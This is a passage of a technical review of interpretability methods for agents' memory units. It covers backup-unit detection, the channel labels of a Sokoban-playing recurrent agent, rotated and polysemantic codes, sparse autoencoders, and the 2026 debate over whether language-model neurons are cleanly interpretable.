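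If changing a unit's value doesn't change the behaviour, the unit may be unused or redundant, and testing it alone can't always show which. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a backup component can look identical to an irrelevant one until the researcher removes the component it backs up. Their example is GPT-2's completion of sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three components called attention heads help the model choose "Mary" over "John". Removing all three reduces the margin between the two names, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

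Their method scores each candidate u by how much its effect grows after the researcher removes a known set S:

growth of u = effect of removing u when S is already gone − effect of removing u when S is intact

This score picked out the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that left S intact. As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and the AUC fell to about 0.40. The method therefore finds backups for the particular heads removed, not just heads that matter in any damaged network.

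If S is the labelled unit in an agent with 128 units, there are 127 candidates. Scoring them takes 256 conditions, including the intact agent and the agent without S, whereas testing every pair in the network would take 8,128. The method can miss a unit with two independent backups, because removing the unit and one backup still leaves the other. In that case, the researcher can train a classifier to predict the label from the remaining units, and remove the group the classifier relies on most.

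Suppose A is the labelled unit and B is such a group. The percentages show how often the agent turns back for the key in two invented cases.

| Removed | A is redundant | A is unused |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 95% |
| A | 94% | 94% |
| B | 92% | 30% |
| A and B | 20% | 30% |

In the first case, removing A lowers performance by 1 percentage point while B is intact and by 72 points once B is gone, so the agent can use either. In the second case, removing A makes almost no difference with or without B, so the agent relies on B alone. The researcher should repeat the test with random groups of the same size in place of B, because an agent that has already lost many units may fail whichever unit is removed next. If A doesn't matter in any of these combinations, "unused" is the better conclusion, but only for the situations tested. A might still matter in a longer maze where the other units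 lose their record of the key.

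## Labelling every channel of a Sokoban-playing agent

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, examined all 96 channels in the memory of an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and labelled 75 of them. Most studies of agents label only a few units, and no other published study seems to have labelled a recurrent agent's memory so completely. The researchers wanted to know whether a network trained only on rewards plans its moves, and where it stores the plan, so many of their labels concern moves the agent has yet to make. The Doom agent's flag units, by contrast, seemed to record events that had already happened.

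### The game and the network

Each Sokoban level is a 10 × 10 grid of floor and walls, with walls around the edge. The agent has to push four boxes onto four target squares. It can't pull a box or push two at once, so pushing a box into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again and gains 10 for finishing the level.

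The agent sees the whole board at every step, as an image with one pixel per square, so it doesn't need memory to know where the boxes are. Memory helps because working out a solution can take more computation than the network does in one step.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained the network using a design by Guez and colleagues. It has three ConvLSTM layers, which are LSTM layers that compute their gates with small image filters, so each channel is a grid with one value per square. Each layer has 32 channels, which makes 96 grids of 100 values in total. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move. It has 1.29 million weights, about a hundredth as many as the smallest GPT-2, according to the conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues).

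The trained agent solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of the medium-difficulty levels that the researchers used for most of their tests. When they made it wait six steps before its first move, it solved 81.3% of the medium-difficulty levels, as one would expect if the agent was still working out its route.

In this network, the LSTM's gated output matters far more than its cell values. Fixing the cell values at their averages at the start of each step reduced the number of solved levels by 21%. Doing the same to the output left no levels solved, so the labels describe the output.

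### A path written on the board

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), the version of the study published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, explains that each path channel has a direction, and that a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box on that square in that direction. Other channels represent the agent's own steps in the same way.

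Suppose a box is at row 2, column 2 of a small open area, its target is at row 4, column 4, and the agent stands just above the box. The agent plans to push the box down twice, walk round to its left side and push it right twice. The table lists which channels would be active at each square.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | – | Agent down | – | – |
| Row 2 | – | Box down, agent down | – | – |
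| Row 3 | Agent down | Box down, agent left | – | – |
| Row 4 | Agent right | Box right, agent right | Box right | (Target) |

The plan is spread across many values and can be read by starting at the box and following the active directions from square to square. After each move, the new image cancels the activation for the step just taken, leaving the rest of the path.

When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, one value per direction and square is not enough, so the network uses separate short-term and long-term channels. If one box will cross a square to the right soon and another will cross it downwards later, the long-term "down" channel is active there well in advance, while the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel. Once the first box has crossed, the suppression ends and the "down" move passes into the short-term channel. Averaged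 over many such crossings, the long-term activation falls after the first move for every direction except "up".

### The 96 labels

| Group | What the activation marks | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | A future push of a box from this square, in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | A future step of the agent from this square, in one direction | 10 |
| Grid next action | The agent's next move, marked at its own square | 4 |
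| Pooled next action | The agent's next move, marked across the whole board | 4 |
| Entity | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Combined path | Future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| No label | – | 21 |

Seven of the box-movement channels and one of the agent-movement channels are long-term. The groups form a chain in which the box paths are used to compute the agent's path, the grid next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's square, and the pooled channels spread that move over the board for the final layers to use.

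Taufeeque and colleagues labelled each channel by watching it while the agent played, forming a hypothesis and then testing it. Correct labels could have looked wrong because some channels signal a planned move with a strongly negative value, and because many channels' values appear a square or so away from the place they refer to. To find each channel's offset, the researchers tried all 25 shifts of up to two squares in each direction and kept the one that fit best. Without this correction, a correct label could fail at almost every square.

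The researchers' notes show that some channels fit their group names better than others. One "box right" channel, number 13 in the middle layer, responds strongly to rightward pushes and hardly at all to anything else the notes mention. The note on a "combined path" channel in the last layer begins "unclear" and suggests that one of its squares tracks elapsed time or expected reward. Another channel marks future positions on the floor, but its values on the outer walls rise steadily through the episode. The note on a further "combined path" channel mentions only leftward pushes, so the channel may belong with the box-movement group. The 75 labelled channels therefore include some with doubtful labels.

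The paper's appendix describes the 21 unlabelled channels as "not very useful", but the main text says that their activations are sometimes important and seem to play a part on harder levels.

### Comparing the channels with later moves

If a box-movement label is right, the channel's activation at a square should predict a push from that square some steps later. The short-term box channels predicted pushes up to ten steps ahead with an AUC above 95% (AUC is the chance that a case where the label holds has a higher activation than one where it doesn't). Beyond ten steps, the long-term channels did better, and together the channels kept the AUC above 95% for moves up to 50 steps away.

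These scores are high, but AUC can be high despite many false positives when the event is rare, and most squares never have a push in a given direction. If only 5 squares in 100 do, half of a channel's active squares could be wrong at an AUC of 95%.

AUC also does not distinguish "the agent will push the box right from here" from "pushing right from here is a good move", because a competent agent mostly makes good moves. Levels that the agent fails to solve would help tell them apart, since a channel that represents the agent's plan should match what the agent does there, including its mistakes, while one that represents good moves should match the correct solution.

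In another check, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from 17 simple variables. Five describe the current board, including the positions of the empty targets. The other twelve describe the future, with three for each direction: where boxes will move, where the agent will move, and whether the next action is in that direction. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and real activations, with and without the future variables. The agent row includes the eight next-action channels.

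| Group | Current board only | With future moves |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 21% | 66% |
| Agent movement and next action | 13% | 51% |
| Combined path | 23% | 48% |
| Entity | 71% | 77% |
| No label | 16% | 40% |

According to the paper's text, the correlations without future moves were below 20% for every channel, but the paper's averages contradict this. The pattern still supports the labels. Including future moves raises the correlation a great deal for the channels whose labels refer to the future, and little for the entity channels, whose labels refer to the present. It also raises the correlation a lot for the unlabelled channels, so many of these probably carry some information about the plan too.

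Even for the box channels, a correlation of 66% accounts for only about 44% of the variation. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, because yes/no variables can't describe a path that forms gradually or one that the network considers and drops. If a channel is active along a route that the agent then abandons, the label "a box will move right from here" is too narrow, and "the network is considering moving a box right from here" fits better. The broader label would need its own test, because any false alarm could be explained as a move that the network considered and dropped.

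### Removing stored values

If the path channels hold the plan, the agent should perform worse when those channels lose what they have built up over earlier steps. To test this, the researchers replaced the values in a group of channels with those the network computes from the previous image alone, starting from an empty memory. This should remove almost nothing from a channel that marks the targets, because one image is enough to find them, but it erases most of what a channel has added to a path over ten steps.

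Doing this to the 59 path channels (box movement, agent movement and combined path) reduced the share of medium levels solved by 57.6% compared with the intact network. Doing it to the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels could have explained part of that difference, so the researchers also tried a random 37 of them, which reduced the share by 41.3%. The path channels therefore carry much more of the information the agent needs from earlier steps.

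This supports the division into groups but not the individual labels, because swapping "box up" and "box down" throughout would have given the same result. The 37 channels include labelled ones as well as all 21 unlabelled ones, so the 10.5% drop doesn't show how much stored information the labels leave out. Repeating the test on the 21 unlabelled channels alone would show this.

### Redirecting the agent

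To test the labels for single directions, Taufeeque and colleagues used a more specific intervention. On 10,000 steps of recorded play, they edited the channels according to their labels to make the agent move in a different direction than it had chosen. They compared the results with those obtained using probes from the 2024 study, classifiers trained to read future moves from many channels at once.

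| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The two scores near 100% are the least surprising, since the next-action channels sit just before the output. The box-movement score is more informative because those channels affect the action only through several later stages. They scored slightly higher than the corresponding probe, but the margins of error overlap (86.3 ± 2.1 against 82.5 ± 2.5). For agent movement, the hand labels did far better than the probe.

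All these figures are generous because an edit counted as a success if the agent could be steered in any of the three other directions. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also reported the average over the three directions, which was 49.3% for the box probe and 7.1% for the agent probe. Some failures are unavoidable, such as when a wall is in the way, but a researcher who needs the agent to go in one particular direction should expect a success rate below 86.3%.

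The agent-movement score of 53.2% is a counterexample to the use claim. If the agent-movement channels determine where the agent steps, editing them should redirect it nearly every time, but no edit worked on almost half of the steps. The researchers explain that these channels affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, a condition they "did not filter for".

The small grid above shows how this could work. Four of the agent's six moves are pushes, and the box channels also encode the direction of those moves. Editing only the agent channels would leave the box channels still encoding the original move. The other two moves, left and then down to get round the box, appear only in the agent channels. The weights are also consistent with this account, since one "agent down" channel receives a copy of a "box down" channel, shifted up one square to where the agent must stand.

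The narrower label, "the agent's next direction from this square when it isn't pushing a box", is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. They would only have to split the 10,000 steps into pushes and other moves and report a score for each. Even the proportion of pushes would help. If the explanation were exactly right, edits would always work on other moves and never on pushes, so other moves would make up 53.2% of the steps. If they actually made up 70%, edits could have worked on at most 76% of them, and something else would have to explain the failures on the rest.

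One possible explanation is redundancy. The 29 combined-path channels also encode future moves, and the edit did not change them. If they were keeping the agent on its original route, editing them together with the agent channels should raise the score even on moves where the agent isn't pushing anything.

If the box and agent scores come from the same 10,000 steps, editing either group alone was enough on at least 39.5% of them (86.3 + 53.2 − 100). On the researchers' explanation, the agent would not be pushing a box on those steps, so the box channels must also influence many of its moves without a push. That is possible, since the agent's route depends on which box it will push and from which side.

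### What the weights add

All the evidence so far comes from recorded play, where many things happen together. The weights are the same in every episode, so they provide a different kind of evidence, and a label can be used to predict what they do. For example, if a channel marks squares from which a box will move right, the network needs some way to extend that path to the right and to turn it.

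Taufeeque and colleagues found weights that extend paths both forwards and backwards. A kernel is the 3 × 3 block of weights that connects one channel to another, so it can move an activation by one square. Some kernels between "box right" channels copy activation one square to the right, which extends a path forwards from a box. Others copy it one square to the left, which extends a path backwards from a target. Turning kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the kernels that extend a path straight ahead, so paths tend to continue in a straight line until something blocks them.

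The other parts of the process also fit the labels:

- Starting: the filters that connect the image to a direction's channels mark squares ahead of each box and squares leading up to each target.
- Stopping: walls, boxes and targets send negative values that prevent the path from running through them.
- Choosing: channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so the strongest direction wins.

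The slow spread of activation also helps explain why the network has 20 box channels for only four directions. Channels in different layers can each extend the path by one square, so the path grows faster with several channels sharing a label than with one.

To test some of these weights directly, the researchers set the kernels between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero on a level with two equally good routes. Both routes then stayed active instead of one. The researchers noticed that paths fade as they get longer, which would explain why the agent fails on very large boards. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares, compared with 15 × 15 before. With a factor of 1.4, on another large level, the path got stuck in a loop.

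A larger test examined what happens at dead ends. When a path hits a wall, the negative value there should spread back along the path and erase it. The researchers found cases of this in 512 levels and made the negative value positive. This saved the neighbouring part of the path in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest that negative values in short-term channels also have other functions, and that filtering out those cases would improve the short-term figure. As with the agent-movement channels, they did not report the filtered result.

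The evidence from the weights may not be fully independent of the labels, because the researchers looked at the kernels after labelling the channels and knew which patterns to expect. The clear patterns in the main text are averages over many kernels, and according to the appendix, most individual "box down" kernels don't show the ideal pattern. A stronger test would have someone who hadn't seen the labels guess the direction of each of the 20 box channels from the kernels alone. They would get about five right by chance.

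### Other training runs and other networks

A network retrained from different random weights will not have the same channels in the same places, so we can't use the label for channel 17 in one run to label channel 17 in another. The same groups of channels can still appear. To look for them without repeating the hand labelling, Taufeeque and colleagues applied an automatic labelling method to four further training runs.

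In the hand-labelled network, the automatic method finds 31 box-movement channels and 7 agent-movement channels, compared with 20 and 10 by hand. At least 11 of its box-movement channels therefore have a different label in the hand-made table, and it misses at least three of the hand-labelled agent-movement channels. Many of the extra box-movement channels may come from the combined-path group, whose members often respond to one direction more than the others. Automatic counts from different runs can be compared with one another, but not with the hand-made table. Even if the counts were similar, it would take interventions in each network to show that the channels have the same effect on behaviour.

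The researchers are fairly confident that their findings hold for any network of this design trained on Sokoban, but say they can't prove it. The evidence from other designs comes from probes, which can combine many channels. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on a smaller version of the network with one layer and one pass per move. The probe predicted box movements with an F1 of 72.3% and did worse on distant moves. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applies probes for the agent's moves to four larger ConvLSTM networks with different numbers of layers, and follows how the decoded plans develop over the first few steps. These results suggest that other networks also represent future moves, but they don't show that any single channel in them deserves a label such as "box right".

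The conference slides end with the question of whether this kind of work could be a test case for automated interpretability. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, have since tried something close to it. They gave a trained Sokoban network to a team of six AI agents, built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and asked whether the network plans. The team was meant to recover 11 results from an earlier study by Bush and colleagues, who had used probes to find plans in such a network. Without internet access, it recovered 8.33 of the 11 on average over three runs. It did better at finding what the network represents than at changing those representations to redirect the Sokoban agent, and it missed the finding that planned paths grow from both ends.

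The study by Bush and colleagues appeared in 2025, so it may have been in the underlying models' training data. But other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19.2% of the results, while the team recovered 75.8%, so memorization alone probably doesn't explain the team's success. The task didn't include labelling every channel.

### Why this network suits labels

Some of the agent's behaviour remains unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box, then another, then the first again to save steps, and the labels don't show how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can make it choose a different path for no apparent reason. The unlabelled channels, more than a fifth of the total, may be involved in both behaviours.

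The more general limit is that this labelling relies heavily on the network's design. The network applies the same filters at every square, and each channel has a value for every square, so a researcher can overlay a channel on the board and see a path. Sokoban also makes labelling easier because a plan consists of moves in four directions from definite squares. The 128 entries in the Doom agent's GRU have no spatial layout, and nothing in the GRU's design encourages training to give each place or direction its own entry. A plan could be spread over many entries, none of which would look like a path.

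## When a single unit is the wrong thing to label

A memory can hold a fact perfectly clearly although none of its units has a good label for it. Two facts and two units are enough to show how. Suppose the maze agent remembers whether it has seen the key (K) and whether it has seen the door (D), with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and that training has produced this code:

unit 1 = 0.4K + 0.4D

unit 2 = 0.4K − 0.4D

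| What the agent has seen | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Door only | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the four situations are equally common, each unit has a correlation of 0.71 with the key and of 0.71 or −0.71 with the door. Guessing the key from either unit alone is right at best 75% of the time. But the sum of the units gives the key exactly, and the difference gives the door. A linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the units, can therefore recover both facts without error. The layers that choose the agent's action also take weighted sums, so the agent loses nothing by storing the facts this way.

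This is a rotated code. On a graph with the two units as axes, the direction that represents the key is at 45 degrees to both. Other angles are possible and harder to notice. At 20 degrees, unit 1 would have a correlation of 0.94 with the key and 0.34 with the door, so "key" would look like a good label for it, with a few unexplained exceptions.

With a threshold of 0.2, a formula search would label unit 1 "key seen OR door seen" and unit 2 "key seen AND NOT door seen", both with a Jaccard similarity of 1. These labels correctly describe when the units are active, but they don't show that the agent can use the two facts separately.

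Ablation gives confusing results too. Suppose the score for turning back at the door is 2.5 × (unit 1 + unit 2), which equals 2 if the agent has seen the key and 0 if it hasn't. Setting unit 1 to zero lowers the score from 2 to 1 when the agent has seen only the key, but also from 0 to −1 when it has seen only the door. Removing the direction that the two units share, with the formula Oskin used, works much better. It changes the "both" code (0.8, 0) into the "door only" code (0.4, −0.4), so it erases the information about the key and keeps the information about the door.

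### Rotated, polysemantic and redundant units

Both units in the example are polysemantic, since each responds to two unrelated things. But a unit can be polysemantic without being part of a rotated code. If unit 2 held something else, a value of 0.4 in unit 1 could mean either the key or the door, and no probe could distinguish them. Each redundant unit, by contrast, has a good label of its own.

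| Code | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Best single-unit correlation with "key seen" | Reading the key without unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact each | Key | Door | 1 | Impossible |
| Redundant | Key | Key | 1 | Always right |
| Rotated | Key + door | Key − door | 0.71 | Right 75% of the time |
| Polysemantic, no partner | Key + door | Something else | 0.71 | Impossible |

A network can also store more facts than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Three facts fit into two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart, and the network can read them easily as long as only one is true at a time. If all three are true, they cancel out, and the units hold the same values as when none is true. The rotated code above can occur even when there are enough units for every fact. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives reasons to distinguish superposition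 from polysemantic neurons.

### Signs in practice

A single unit may be the wrong thing to label if its label grows with every counterexample. A researcher who labels unit 1 "key seen" finds it active in an episode with only the door, and changes the label to "key or door seen". In a larger memory, later counterexamples might add a lamp and then a dead end. Each revision accounts for the case that prompted it but doesn't help predict when else the unit will be active. This sign isn't conclusive, because a unit that represents one concept can produce the same pattern if that concept is missing from the researcher's list.

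If every unit correlates only weakly with a fact but a linear probe on all the units predicts it well, this suggests that the fact is spread across units. A unit that mixes n independent facts in equal amounts has a correlation of 1/√n with each, which is 0.45 for five facts and 0.32 for ten. Adding units to the probe one at a time shows how widely a fact is spread. In the blind navigation agents of Wijmans and colleagues, a probe for collisions needed about ten of the 3,072 units. The probe also needs testing on new episodes and on an untrained copy of the agent. Even a probe that predicts "key seen" well may be using the agent's position and the time, without any record of the key.

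The third sign appears when the researcher retrains the agent from different random weights. If the code's angle to the units is an accident of training, a probe will find the same facts in every run, but the best single unit for a fact will score well in some runs and badly in others. Unit numbers don't match between runs, so the researcher should compare each run's best score for the fact.

Another check takes less compute because it needs only one agent. The researcher multiplies all the recorded hidden states by the same random rotation and repeats the search for labels. The rotated memory contains the same information, so probes do equally well, but each entry is an arbitrary mixture of the original units. In a memory of 128 entries that vary equally and independently, a fact stored along a random direction would have a correlation of only about 0.25 with the best entry. A correlation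 of 0.9 with one of the original units would be far above that. With only two units, the best one would have an average correlation of 0.90 at a random angle, so a high correlation there is no evidence that training gave the fact its own unit.

This check matters because people find patterns in random mixtures of neurons too, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did.

### Sparse autoencoder features in a rule-learning agent

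If the facts lie along unknown directions, a sparse autoencoder can search for the directions without a list of concepts. Tan and colleagues trained one on the agent that sorts shapes into buckets, in the Game of Hidden Rules. At the start of each episode, the game picks one of two rules:

| Shape | Bucket under the first rule | Bucket under the second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
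| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The board holds nine objects, and an object disappears when the agent puts it in the right bucket. The agent is never told the rule, so its first move is a test. An ideal player would get that move wrong in half of the episodes and make no other mistakes, which averages about 0.056 mistakes per object. In the episodes Tan and colleagues show, the agent starts by assuming the second rule and switches after a rejection. The agent is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. Unlike a recurrent network, it has no hidden state to carry forward, so it processes up to eight previous rounds again before every move.

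The autoencoder turns each 256-number vector h from the agent's decision points into a long list of feature activations z, none of them negative. The numbering suggests more than 8,700 features. Training minimises

(error in rebuilding h)² + β × (sum of z) + 0.1 × (error in predicting the agent's action scores)²

The middle term keeps most features at zero. The last term, which the usual method does not include, pushes the features to carry information about the agent's next move.

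To score a concept such as "circle chosen", Tan and colleagues selected every feature with a P(label | active) of at least 0.8. They then measured how often at least one selected feature was active when the concept held, and how often the concept held when at least one was active. They repeated the first measurement with cut-offs from 0.30 to 0.98 and averaged the results.

| Concepts | P(any active \| label), average over cut-offs | P(any active \| label), cut-off 0.8 | P(label \| any active), cut-off 0.8 |
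|---|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 |

The perfect scores for buckets overstate how well the selected features identify the agent's choice. At least one of a bucket's features was active every time the agent chose that bucket, but when any of them was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only about half the time. Features that are each right 80% of the time can be much less accurate as a group if they are active on the same correct decisions but on different wrong ones. For example, if four features are all active on the same 40 correct decisions, and each is also active on ten different wrong ones, the group is right on 40 of 80. Because P(any active | label) is 1 for buckets, the fraction of the group's activations that are correct equals its Jaccard similarity, which averages 0.51. The averages for shapes imply a Jaccard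 similarity of about 0.60, so shapes did better on this measure, which counts both missed cases and false activations. The bucket scores are also partly due to the extra training term, which trained the features to predict the agent's move, and the bucket is part of that move.

The single features are easier to interpret, but they describe combinations. The feature for the first probing move, which fits the label "trying the second rule", depends on a shape (circle), a bucket (1) and how early the move comes in the episode. The active groups of features also change with the switch between rules. In one episode under the first rule, the agent tries a triangle in bucket 2, and the triangle and bucket 2 groups are active. After the rejection, it tries bucket 3, and the bucket 3 group replaces the bucket 2 group.

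The training penalty helps explain why features describe combinations. In the two-unit example, representing "both seen" with one feature for the key and one for the door takes activations of 0.57 each, or 1.13 in total. A separate "both seen" feature needs only 0.8, so an autoencoder with spare features would learn one. Flag units make this more likely because facts such as "key seen" and "door seen" stay true once they become true, so most are true together late in an episode. An autoencoder trained on a memory made of flag units may therefore produce features for stages of the episode instead of one feature per fact.

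Tan and colleagues name three limits: the two rules are closely related, the evidence from the episodes is qualitative, and scoring features in groups can hide redundancy. They used the autoencoder only to analyse recorded activity, so they did not test whether changing a feature changes the agent's move. Without scores for the 256 original numbers on the same measures, we can't tell how much the autoencoder improved on single units.

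In language models, features that track a behaviour often don't control it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a standard ranking put first barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, but the pattern held across four models. Predictions based on correlation got the direction of an ablation's effect right in only 17% to 35% of cases where there was an effect. Predictions based on the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation, were right in 91% to 97%. Gradients are just as easy to calculate for a game agent, so a researcher could use them to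 choose which features to test.

Sparse autoencoders have their own problems. Barez and colleagues list features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when the autoencoder is retrained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies its warning about untrained networks to sparse autoencoders as well as probes.

### Directions and loops in recurrent policies

Barez and colleagues trace the search for directions in a recurrent memory to Elman, who in 1991 applied principal component analysis to a small recurrent network and followed the path of its hidden state as the network processed sentences word by word.

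In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed such paths in agents that navigate mazes or play simple video games. The agents played the same level many times in a row and kept their memory between episodes, so they could use what they had learned about the level. After a few episodes, the hidden state settled into a closed loop that it repeated in every later episode. This happened with GRUs, simpler recurrent networks and a newer design called Mamba, and with two very different training methods. Agents that behaved similarly had loops of similar shapes.

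Li and colleagues tested how stable the loops are by running pairs of episodes, one with a tiny change, and measuring the gap δ between the two at each step. Their indicator is the average of log(δ at the next step / δ now). A value of −0.02 would mean the gap shrinks by about 2% per step and falls to 14% of its original size after 100 steps. The values were mostly negative for trained networks and positive for random ones. Larger disturbances to the memory or to the agent's position also faded.

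If an agent's memory state follows a loop and returns to it after a disturbance, a single change to one unit may disappear before the agent reaches the place where the information matters. This is another reason to hold the unit at the changed value instead of setting it once. A unit's activation may also rise and fall with the agent's progress round the loop, so "halfway through the route" should be among the candidate labels.

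Li and colleagues tested shared directions by intervening on them. They found these directions with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of two sets of measurements that correlate most strongly. An agent given an intact hidden state to start from typically reached its loop after about 50 steps. When they first randomised the top shared directions in that state, the typical time returned to the baseline of about 250 steps. Those directions therefore seem to carry most of the information that made the borrowed memory useful. To show that the effect is specific to them, randomising the same number of other directions must leave the time near 50 steps. Even then, the result would not show what the directions represent, so they would still need labels.

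### Building concept slots into the network

Another option is to design the network so that its decisions have to pass through a few separate parts. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, did this for teams of agents, including teams that fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft. Each agent sees only its own surroundings and summarises its history in a hidden state. The network then computes several concept slots from that state. For each slot, it computes one vector for "present", another for "absent" and a probability p, and combines them:

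slot = p × present vector + (1 − p) × absent vector

The agent estimates how good each action is from the slots alone, using learned weights that set how much each slot counts at that moment, given the whole team's slots. A hidden unit can have little or no part in the agent's choice of action, but this is true of a slot only if its weight or its effect on the estimates is close to zero.

A researcher still has to find out what each slot represents. During training, a second network has to rebuild the agent's observation from the slots, which ties them to things the agent can see, but the formula allows two slots to hold the sum and difference of two features instead of one feature each. The network also computes the "present" and "absent" vectors from the agent's history, so a slot can carry information even when p stays the same. Sun and colleagues mention this kind of leak as a known problem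 of earlier concept-based networks.

They tracked slots around the death of an enemy and switched slots on or off in 10 episodes per setting. An enemy's death is a clear event for testing an onset, but it changes several things at once, including the number of attackers and the best next target. Ten episodes per setting are enough to detect only large effects. If a team won nine of ten battles with a slot on and five of ten with it off, a gap at least that large would occur about 14% of the time even if the slot had no effect.

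Slots also can't help explain an agent that somebody else has already trained, because they are an option only for researchers who are free to choose the design.

### The 2026 dispute over neurons

In late 2026, researchers began to dispute whether single units usually have clear meanings, mostly in language models. The standard view had been that they don't. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron turned out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. Its example was a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers at Anthropic still held this view in August 2026. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) write in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron contributes to several features, and that the context determines which ones.

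Nick Cammarata argued the opposite in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped establish the standard view, but now thinks it rested on misread evidence. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He also retrained an old image network with modern improvements and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

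Cammarata argues that most apparent mixtures result from growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one includes.

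His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested parts of this more formally on another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They found that most neurons had a single role or one role that far outweighed the others, and that a written description predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The comparison was with random text, which makes the test easier, just as an empty corridor is an easy negative case for a Doom agent. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and their descriptions work best for strong activations.

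Later work from Anthropic, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), gave the neuron view some support by looking at what neurons add to a language model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron adds the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when the question is who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron's output is the same. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That figure doesn't count neurons that contribute unrelated concepts at different times. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so a neuron having one function doesn't mean that a fact depends on only one neuron.

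The first critical replies concern a different part of the argument. Tigges and colleagues reported that ablating the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. To stay within that limit, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 for each word or part of a word. That makes a full explanation of any one prediction longer, but it doesn't show that the neurons have mixed meanings. A test of the 90% figure is still to come, according to the post.

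Both sides accept that many neurons are active in situations that look unrelated. They disagree about whether those situations share something, whether weak activations count, and whether a neuron's job is defined by what activates it or by what it does. None of these results comes from the memory of a game agent, where some of the definitions would be easy to meet. Unit 2 in the rotated example has a positive pole for "key but not door" and a negative pole for "door but not key". If each pole is counted separately, the unit might pass as having one job per pole, even though the code is as mixed as it can be. A definition based on a unit's output is also easier to satisfy in an agent, because two unrelated situations will often call for the same one of five actions.

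### What to expect from an agent's memory

The gates are the best reason to expect single facts in single units. A GRU has one update gate per entry, so it keeps or replaces each entry separately. If the key and the door are stored in separate entries, the agent can forget the door and keep the key by clearing one entry. In the rotated code, doing this means changing the memory from (0.8, 0) to (0.4, 0.4). No gate can scale the second entry from 0 to 0.4, so the network has to write a new value there, and the right value depends on whether the agent has seen the key. Facts that must be remembered for different lengths of time should therefore tend to end up in different entries.

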